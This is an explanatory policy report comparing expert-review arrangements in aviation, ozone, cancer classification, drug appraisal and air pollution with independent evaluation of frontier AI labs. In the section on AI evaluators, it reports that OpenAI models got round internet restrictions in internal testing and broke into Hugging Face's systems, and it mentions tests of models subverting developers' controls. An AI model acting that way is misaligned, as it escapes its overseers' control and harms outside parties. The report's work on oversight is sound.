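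The system's defenders argue that the parties check one another. Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB in Congress, told Salon that each party has to convince the others, and that they all want to avoid blame. The Boeing 737's rudder problems support both views. After a 1991 crash in Colorado, Boeing and United Airlines found another 737 with rudder problems and ran their own tests before telling the NTSB. Boeing's later tests showed that the rudder could jam, and the company reported this and paid well over $100 million for a redesign.

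The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a review from the research organisation RAND. In the resulting report, *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system usually works well, although conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They found that concern had grown because crashes had come to cost companies more and because the NTSB's findings matter so much in lawsuits over them. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's finding of probable cause in court, but they can use the facts that the companies' own engineers helped to gather.

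RAND's main remedy was to make experts from universities and government laboratories full participants in investigations. Hall defended the party system and, as Flight International reported, blamed the White House budget office for refusing him more staff. Carol Carmody, a nominee to the board, told senators in 2000 that she liked RAND's proposal to survey outside laboratories and universities for expertise, and she called the party system "eminently reasonable" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nominations of John J. Goglia for Reappointment, and Carol J. Carmody*, 2002). Seven years after the review, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* found that the NTSB had signed agreements with NASA and worked closely with military laboratories, but outside experts still played only a supporting role.

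Companies can also try to influence a report after the technical analysis is done. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after its tail fin broke off. Ellen Engleman Conners, the NTSB's chairman at the time of the final report, said that the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, had put board members under intense pressure over the wording. A divided board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, putting more weight on the design of the rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training. Carmody, by then a member, dissented. The new order matched the board's latest safety recommendations, so the vote doesn't prove that lobbying worked. Conners said that lobbying had caused delays but had not changed any outcome.

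The NTSB can penalize companies that break its rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight near Portland, Oregon. That June, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and suggested possible causes. The NTSB complained in a letter to the company that some of the details were wrong or new to its investigators. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to its information and the right to question others at the hearing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The NTSB can also issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), though Salon reported that it rarely did.

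The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but by 2007 about 83% of the more than 12,000 it had issued had led to acceptable safety improvements. That is a much clearer effect on decisions than most advisory bodies can show.

### Engineers and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and solvents, damage the ozone layer. In 1979 two US studies estimated how far the country could cut its CFC use at any price, one at 25% and the other at 50%. Both relied heavily on information from industry, which supporters of larger cuts didn't have the technical knowledge to rebut. By 2002 the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

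In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), Edward Parson gives an expert panel much of the credit for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty whose history he later published as *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). The 1987 treaty required countries to halve their CFC use, and its members then asked the panel how much further they could go. Most of the early experts on the panel, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), came from companies that used the chemicals. They worked in separate groups on solvents, refrigerants and other uses. The organisers at first excluded the CFC producers, which had a long record of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990.

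The panel reported what was technically possible and left the decisions to governments. It often found that cuts could go further and faster than people had thought, and its findings usually proved right or slightly too cautious. In 1990 governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Parson explains that the treaty had already committed governments to a cut, so companies that used CFCs urgently needed substitutes. In the working groups, they could solve problems that even the largest of them couldn't solve alone. Electronics firms, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and some found they could make boards that didn't need cleaning. The panel's work also protected the companies from antitrust law, which can otherwise make it risky for competitors to cooperate.

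The organisers also chose experts whose knowledge overlapped but whose interests differed. A firm selling one substitute sat alongside firms selling others, and alongside users who would have to pay if the change came too fast. If someone exaggerated a claim, others could therefore recognise it and had a reason to say so.

The same method failed when these conditions were missing. When companies thought they could block further controls, they didn't participate seriously and the reports were weak. Participants also held back information when a finding might decide what happened to one company's product.

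Parson was arguing for similar panels on climate change. The CFC phase-out also sped up because evidence of ozone loss was growing and because DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The panel probably did more to show companies how to switch than to persuade governments that companies should.

In 2012 the treaty's members adopted a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines for TEAP. Its experts must disclose their interests every year, and the guidelines provide for recusal. By then companies had a more direct stake in some of the panel's advice, because governments relied on it when they granted exemptions for particular uses.

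### Cancer reviews and the glyphosate dispute

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. A working group of independent scientists reviews the research and votes. Scientists who have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as invited specialists. They join the discussion but don't vote, and under IARC's (2019) rules they can't chair a meeting or draft text about the cancer data. Companies can send observers, who have a smaller role still. At a 2018 meeting on IARC's procedures, one observer worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments and send her. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) disclosed this beside her name.

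In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto. In November 2015 EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

Industry groups have criticized how IARC treats company scientists. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, complained that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. The council also wanted public comment and independent peer review before IARC publishes its conclusions. Schachtman (2026), in a monograph for the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, devotes a chapter to what he calls the hazards of IARC's gatekeeping on conflicts of interest.

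In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, the cancer epidemiologist Peter Infante defends the agency against what he describes as a campaign to discredit its reviews and cut its funding. He argues that experts without conflicts should settle scientific disagreements. The EPA had dropped Infante himself from its glyphosate panel in 2016 after a pesticide trade association disputed his neutrality.

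The only invited specialist at the glyphosate meeting was Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist. IARC denied him a vote because he had a part-time post with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the classification, he began advising lawyers who were suing Monsanto. Critics say this discredits the result, but IARC's rule had kept him from voting on it. His earlier work for IARC is a better reason for concern. In 2014 he chaired the group that recommended which substances IARC should review next, and glyphosate was among them. IARC's restrictions on invited specialists did not limit their influence over which substances it reviewed.

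The choice of evidence probably explains more of IARC's disagreement with EFSA over glyphosate than the exclusion of company scientists does. IARC used only publicly available studies, but EFSA also considered unpublished ones that manufacturers had submitted. EFSA judged glyphosate alone, while IARC included studies of the products that contain it. In 2017 Reuters reported that the IARC group's chairman, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished results from a large study of US farm workers that found no link with cancer. Blair testified under oath that the results would have affected the group's analysis, but its rules didn't allow it to use them. An invited specialist from a company would have faced the same restriction.

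In response to the wider pressure, IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended that the agency renew its commitment to transparency and to disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. IARC kept the category of invited specialist.

### Drafting the EU's code for AI companies

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how they can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts chaired or co-chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. The chairs published three drafts, took written comments from participants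 on each, and met model providers in separate workshops. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that the process favoured the largest companies. Providers could talk to the chairs directly in workshops, while most other participants had to submit questions through an online tool and depend on votes to get them raised. The groups also objected that one of the consultancies helping the Commission run the process was a business partner of Microsoft. Critics pointed to the third draft, which had moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that companies must always assess to an optional one. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

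Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. The Act lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up the code and gives civil society a supporting role, so the chairs didn't invent the difference. Only providers can explain in detail whether a proposed test would work on their models. The change to the list of risks may also have a legal explanation, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much older AI systems can discriminate too.

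The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. In February 2025 Google's Kent Walker criticised the draft for going beyond the Act, including on outside testing. The final code kept outside testing, with exceptions. Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The companies may still have influenced the code, since a company can win important changes and complain about the rest. If the AI Office had published every comment with the chairs' response, as the IPCC does, outsiders could have traced which changes followed company requests.

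The more basic problem is that the code is a set of rules. When a provider told a workshop that a measure was too difficult, it was both supplying a fact and arguing about its own obligations. The chairs had no power to demand the records needed to separate the two. The CFC studies of 1979 faced a similar difficulty.

### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

| What helped | Where | Does it hold for frontier labs? |
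|---|---|---|
| Public staff can analyse the evidence themselves | Aviation | In a few countries with well-funded AI institutes |
| Participants have expertise in common but different interests | Aviation, ozone | Often after an incident, much less on rules for the whole industry |
| Government has already set the goal | Ozone | Partly in the EU, rarely for decisions on releasing a model |
| Outsiders hold the evidence or can demand it | Aviation, cancer | Rarely before release |
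| Withholding information is costly | Aviation, to some extent | In the EU, which can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The party system would fit an AI incident better than a release decision. Suppose criminals use a lab's model to break into a hospital. The lab, the hospital, the maker of the software with the security hole, and the company that built the criminals' tool on top of the model would each prefer to blame another. Government investigators could make them all parties, as the NTSB does with an airline and a manufacturer. But crash investigators can collect the wreckage themselves, while most of the evidence of the break-in would be in the lab's usage records. Investigators of an AI incident would need the legal power to copy those records on the first day, before anyone decided what was relevant.

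Before a model is released, unlike after an accident, the lab has no other party to blame, and it may be the only party that knows the model. A government institute could still divide the work as the NTSB does in a trial of how much the model helps novice hackers. Lab engineers would set up the model, point out mistakes in the factual record, and sign a promise to withhold nothing relevant. Institute staff would choose the tasks and analyse the results, and the lab could publish its own interpretation next to theirs. Engineers from rival labs could learn trade secrets by taking part. Security companies that defend hospitals and banks are better placed to join, because they understand break-ins and will have to deal with the consequences.

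The institute needs staff who can do the analysis without the lab's help. RAND worried about whether the NTSB's staff could do this as much as it worried about conflicts of interest. NTSB staff were working about 52 hours a week, and 40% of the most experienced said they were getting no training. An institute that loses its best people to the labs would soon have to accept the companies' interpretation along with their facts.

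For industry-wide rules, the ozone case suggests that the government should set a goal before asking company experts how to reach it. If the government asks an AI lab whether it can limit how much its models help with dangerous hacking, the lab has a reason to say no, as CFC makers did. Once the limit is law, the lab has a reason to find a way to meet it and perhaps to share safeguards with others. The government could still set an impossible limit, so the law would need a review date and a way to change the limit. The ozone treaty had both, but CFC customers were also eager to switch to substitutes. A lab's customers usually want a more capable model, and few would pay extra for one that is less useful to people attacking someone else.

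IARC's category of invited specialist would be the easiest of these arrangements to adopt. Under it, the six company scientists on the UN's AI panel could explain how models work without voting on findings about their employers. That would make the panel fairer, but its members still wouldn't see the labs' unpublished test results.

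## Testing company evidence through independent reviewers

Outside reviewers can sometimes check a company's unpublished evidence. Public bodies dealing with medicines and air pollution have had such reviewers recalculate results from data held by others. Frontier AI labs have recently begun to admit outside reviewers too, mostly on the labs' own terms.

### Rerunning a drug company's figures

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on whether new drugs are worth their price. The company first submits its trial results and a working economic model, usually a spreadsheet, which estimates how much longer and better patients will live and what that will cost. The model's main output is the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health or its equivalent. For many years NICE accepted most drugs that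 cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

A university team, working under contract to a public research funder, then has a few weeks to check the submission. It looks for trials the company left out, sends the company questions, checks the spreadsheet for mistakes, and reruns it with assumptions the team finds more plausible. The company can point out factual errors in the team's report but can't change its conclusions. A separate committee, which includes doctors, economists and lay members, reads the submission and the report and decides what to recommend. Companies now pay NICE a fee for each appraisal, but they don't choose the team or the committee.

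In an appraisal that ended in 2014, Sanofi wanted NICE to recommend aflibercept for bowel cancer that had spread and progressed after earlier chemotherapy. Sanofi estimated a cost of about £36,000 per QALY, while reviewers from the University of York estimated about £54,000. Both figures came from the same trial of 1,226 patients, in which median survival was 13.5 months with the drug and 12.1 months without it. Sanofi had to extend the survival curves past the end of the trial to estimate the average gain, which its model put at 4.7 months. An average can exceed a median when a few patients live much longer, so the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, but much of the gain came after the period the trial had observed. The size of the gain mattered because NICE could then accept up to about £50,000 per QALY for a drug that gave people near the end of life at least three more months. The committee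 turned aflibercept down.

The reviewers could test Sanofi's estimate without accusing the company of dishonesty. They needed only the working spreadsheet, which let them vary one assumption at a time and see how each change affected the answer. Company estimates do tend to favour the company's own product. Alec Miners and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2005 that companies' cost figures were generally more favourable than those of university groups that had assessed the same treatments for NICE.

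This method is limited because reviewers can rerun a model but not a trial, and they can't analyse a trial they don't know about. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years asking Roche for its full trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments had already stockpiled. After Roche handed them over in 2013, the researchers found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Public trial registers now make missing evidence easier to spot.

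### A research institute that both sides pay for

In the NICE system the public pays the reviewers. The Health Effects Institute, founded in the United States in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, gets about half its core funding from the EPA and half from the makers of vehicles and engines. A research committee of independent scientists, rather than the funders, picks the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing the work, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside them. The institute publishes findings whether or not they are welcome and takes no position on policy.

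The Health Effects Institute's hardest assignment concerned two studies of air pollution and death. The Harvard Six Cities study (1993) followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A study using American Cancer Society data (1995) covered more than 550,000 adults in 151 metropolitan areas and found a 17% gap. In 1997 the EPA relied on both to set its first limits on fine particles, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality and wouldn't publish their records, but it agreed to let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis.

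The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked the data files against original questionnaires and death certificates, then recalculated the main results. It got 28% where Harvard had reported 26%, and 18% where the Cancer Society study had reported 17%. It then tested whether the effect disappeared when it added other personal characteristics and pollutants or used other statistical methods. The link between pollution and death mostly survived. It weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and it was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide was also strongly associated with deaths. The institute published all these results in 2000.

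Most people on both sides accepted the result. The industry had helped to pay for the check and could hardly call the institute an arm of the EPA, while the original researchers knew that outsiders had examined their files and reproduced their numbers. The team had also reported the complications, which a friendly review might have left out. But acceptance was never complete, and a congressional committee subpoenaed the data in 2013. In 2018 Scott Pruitt's EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose underlying data weren't public, and a court threw out the rule in 2021. Still, the reanalysis settled the narrower charge that Harvard had miscalculated or hidden that its result depended on one convenient method.

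The review of Harvard's data showed that a trusted intermediary can check confidential data without publishing them, which is roughly what AI evaluators now try to do. But Harvard had a strong reason to open its files, because a major regulation depended on them, and it didn't choose the reviewers.

### What AI evaluators can see

An independent evaluator is a body outside the company that tests its AI systems or checks its safety claims. Government institutes were among the first to do this before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models at public expense under voluntary agreements with labs, but neither can require access or stop a release. They published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Brundage and colleagues note that the institutes' testing identified safety problems that developers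 fixed before release.

Most outside tests have looked at a nearly finished model through an external connection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses a lot, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. No test of the final version could have caught what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

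Labs have therefore started to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts, and several more have followed.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What they examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Systems that monitor AI agents inside the company | Covered only some of the systems |
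| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site | The Hugging Face break-in | Couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Internal systems, through company equipment | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Free conversation only with pre-approved staff |
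| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confined to those tests |

The October arrangement between Anthropic and METR is the most generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like access" and promises that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six also have workspace in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar in September, but critics think the company delivered less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She wants evaluators to talk freely to employees, who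 can point out what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

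The labs' evaluators have an advantage over NICE because they can sometimes examine the product itself as well as the company's analysis of it, but a disadvantage because the company decides what "access" includes. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI sets the rules for resolving disputes, cooling-off periods and publication, even though it is the company under review. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators see whatever employees doing comparable risk work see, and that the developer give reasons for any refusal. The EU's AI panel has a legal route to company documents through officials, but no evaluator in the table does.

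### What they may publish

METR's first report under the October arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much publication rules matter. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers speed up. The agreement let METR disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

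Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are similar in some ways and tighter in others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential to the pilot.

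Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers. But when evaluators find that the company's safety tests are weak, delay mostly helps the company, and a new model may have replaced the one they evaluated by the time the report appears.

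NICE also redacts documents, because companies submit confidential prices and unpublished results, but the committee that makes the decision reads the full version. In AI there is usually no such committee. Only METR and Anthropic staff have seen all the evidence behind METR's October conclusions. METR's summary is probably much better than the company's own, but a minister has to trust it, because no public official can check whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should in some cases get the full report. This seems the simplest improvement on current practice, because officials already handle secrets, and giving a report to five cleared officials reveals nothing to a rival lab.

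### Shares, fees and who chooses

Audit teams, like advisory panels, may include experts who hold lab shares, and excluding all of them might leave too few qualified people. In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any shares. A recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. The paper leaves harder cases open, such as former staff who can't sell their shares quickly, or an auditor whose pension fund holds an index that includes the lab's investors.

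Anthropic's policy, which is simpler and stricter on paper, is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues' compromise is reasonable during a shortage, but disclosure was a weak safeguard in the coin-jar experiments, and a subcontractor with a narrow task can still shape the result if nobody else on the team understands that task. The team could reduce this danger by letting shareholders explain a system but not judge it, similar to how IARC treats its invited specialists.

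Reviewers can also depend financially on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments, but it acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free usage, which it needs for its research. Commercial auditors will need to be paid. Brundage and colleagues guess, with high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. A lab could easily afford this. One million dollars is about 0.01% of Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. But even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report.

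Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators with how banks used credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator, pay for finished stages of work and never see the findings. They cite the Health Effects Institute as a model for adding some public money. NICE also charges the company a fee without letting it choose the reviewer. Who chooses the reviewer probably matters more than who pays.

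Current arrangements fail this test because the labs choose their own reviewers. Two of those reviewers also have commercial ties. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to its own clients. Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's assessors, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He describes Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI as a lot like contract work. The reviewers' work may still be good, but a government shouldn't count it as independent checking.

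The people making these proposals would benefit from more demand for evaluation. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. But their proposals would also subject evaluators to inspection and possible loss of credentials, which is stricter than self-interest would suggest.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and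 sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Incident reports are useful to advisers because the company doesn't choose when an incident happens. However, the company does decide, at least at first, whether an event was serious enough to count as an incident. Whistleblower protection is a partial check on that decision.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring large developers to publish frameworks and, from 2028, to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. The developer picks the auditor, as banks did with rating agencies. The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), not the safety of the models. A lab with a vague framework might pass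 more easily than a lab with a demanding one, because it has promised less. An Illinois audit will show officials whether a company does what it says, but not whether a new model helps hackers.

A second California law, SB 813, passed in September 2026, created an official designation for verification organisations, though developers don't have to use a designated organisation. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Developers would no longer decide which organisations qualify, but they might still choose among those that do.

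### Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence should be a valid evaluation result alongside pass and fail, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A report should list separately what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may.

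For years, NICE has ended an appraisal without making a recommendation if the company doesn't submit evidence for its drug. The health service then won't routinely pay for the drug, so the company loses sales.

METR has come close to this kind of independent review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the argument relied on an internal staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign since the model's release that it had automated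 a major field.

METR had thus assessed separately whether the company was right and whether it had shown that it was right. An official needs both answers. The first helps with the decision about this model, and the second affects how much to trust the company's next report, when there may not be months of public use to provide further evidence.

Someone has to decide what happens after a finding of insufficient evidence, and that is a policy decision. If nothing happens, a lab loses little by not cooperating. If the finding automatically blocks a release, an evaluator with high standards could block almost anything, because some questions about AI have no reliable test yet. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when no validated method exists. The consequence in that case ought to differ from the consequence for withholding evidence, because the lab can't solve the problem by opening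 its files.

### Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Sanofi and its reviewers argued about how to interpret a trial whose rules neither could change afterwards. Drug companies register their trials and fix the main outcome in advance, and regulators often comment on the design before patients enrol. By contrast, an AI lab can design its own test, run it several ways and choose which version to report.

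Suppose a lab reports that its model breaks into 30% of a set of test networks, with one attempt at each. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts per network would get the model into 97% of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A reviewer with only the written report would have to accept the 30%, but one who also had the model and the test software could rerun the test with ten attempts, as the York team reran Sanofi's spreadsheet. So the most important NICE rule to copy is that the company must hand over something reviewers can run. Kalkar and colleagues add another useful rule from medicine, that a plan should name the question, the model version and the methods before testing starts. The evaluator should write that plan and keep some of the tests secret so that the lab can't train its model on them.

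Time is a bigger obstacle. A NICE appraisal commonly takes most of a year, and the air pollution reanalysis took about three years. That delay was acceptable because fine particles affected lungs in 2000 much as they had in 1993. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading labs, so an annual audit would span about six releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and each finding to lapse when those conditions change. Evaluators already inside a company can work faster than a new team that must first negotiate a contract. This is a good argument for permanent arrangements like the one at Anthropic, provided someone other than the company chooses and rotates the evaluators.

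NICE also has leverage that AI evaluators lack. A drug company submits its spreadsheet because the health service is its main customer in England. Governments could likewise refuse to buy AI models that an independent team hasn't checked, but a lab with a billion users could do without the contract. A lab would probably hand over its test software as routinely as Sanofi handed over its spreadsheet only if the government had the power to delay a release.

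An institute modelled on the Health Effects Institute would suit questions that don't need quick answers. One is whether success in hacking exercises predicts real break-ins, which will matter for many generations of models and can't be answered well without the labs' usage records. Those records contain private conversations, as Harvard's contained private medical histories, but a jointly funded institute could analyse them under confidentiality agreements. Half its money would come from government and half from several labs, and none of these funders would appoint its research committee. It would need enough participating labs to survive any one of them leaving, and a guarantee that they hand over complete records, since a reanalysis can only check the records it is given. Krewski's team could compare Harvard's data with death certificates issued by others, but most of what happens inside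 a lab has no outside record.

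## Who appoints advisers and who can dismiss them

Governments commission the reviews, choose the panels and receive the reports, and they have interests too. A minister who has promised to attract AI investment would rather not hear that a new model is dangerous, and one who has promised to rein in the labs may not want to hear that it's safe. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and sometimes own part of the industry, as the US government has since it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Conflict-of-interest forms don't cover any of this because they list only the adviser's interests.

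An official can bias advice without editing it by picking advisers whose views are known, asking them a convenient question, or withholding their report. If that fails, the official can replace them.

### What US law requires of advisory committees

The main US safeguard is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which The Wildlife Society describes as an attempt to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions. Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, its cost and the official it reports to. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. The agency announces meetings in advance, opens them to the public and releases the minutes and working papers. It can close a session, for example to protect trade secrets,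 but must give its reasons in writing.

The Act lets the official who wants the advice choose the members, and no outside body has to nominate or approve them. Federal courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement that membership be "fairly balanced". The Act doesn't protect members from dismissal, and an agency can usually close a committee it created. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended two committees of unpaid experts who advised the Census Bureau, telling members that the committees' purposes "have been fulfilled", according to the Associated Press's *Census Bureau under Trump cuts loose expert advisers who work for free*.

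FACA generally doesn't require subcommittees that report to a full committee to meet in public, and it exempts groups made up only of federal officials. In 2005 an appeals court applied the second exemption to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, holding that outsiders who joined its discussions didn't count as members unless they had a vote or a veto. A task force of officials could therefore consult AI companies in private for months without violating FACA.

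Groups that meet only to exchange facts or information are also exempt. This is awkward for anyone who wants to separate facts from policy, because a government could argue that a panel making no recommendations doesn't have to meet in public. The US Department of Energy tried a version of this argument in 2025.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2009 the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions, and the second Trump administration wanted to repeal it. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists who doubted mainstream climate research to write a report. Shortly before that, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

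The five called themselves the Climate Working Group and met in private. The Energy Department released their report in July, when the EPA proposed the repeal. The proposal cited the report 22 times, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that sued over the working group together with the Union of Concerned Scientists, chose which records to highlight, but they are still revealing. In April 2025 an Energy Department official told the five that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. Another email mentions a deadline that would come from the EPA, and a third says the EPA would wait for the work and include it in its rule. The EPA later told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with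 the group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*). That could be literally true if only Energy Department staff communicated with the group, but the five still knew which decision their findings were for.

The department's stated aim was to "provide clarity and balance". That's a respectable reason to consult dissenters, who may see mistakes others have missed. But Wright appointed only dissenters, whereas an adversarial panel would have included their opponents.

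More than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of the report within about five weeks. They could work that fast because the temperature records and the studies it cited were public. If hand-picked advisers wrote a report on an unreleased AI model, critics would not have public data to check its claims.

The government first argued in court that the group had only exchanged facts. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported that Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025. By then the department had dissolved the group, and its lawyers argued that the case no longer mattered. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* quotes the judge as saying that the government's later filings ignored the alleged violations.

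On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the group had been a federal advisory committee, had given the department "advice and recommendations" on policy, and had broken the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that the government had repaired the harm by releasing the group's records, as he had required in the preceding months. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act. The judgment didn't require the department to withdraw the report, which was still on government websites on the day of the ruling.

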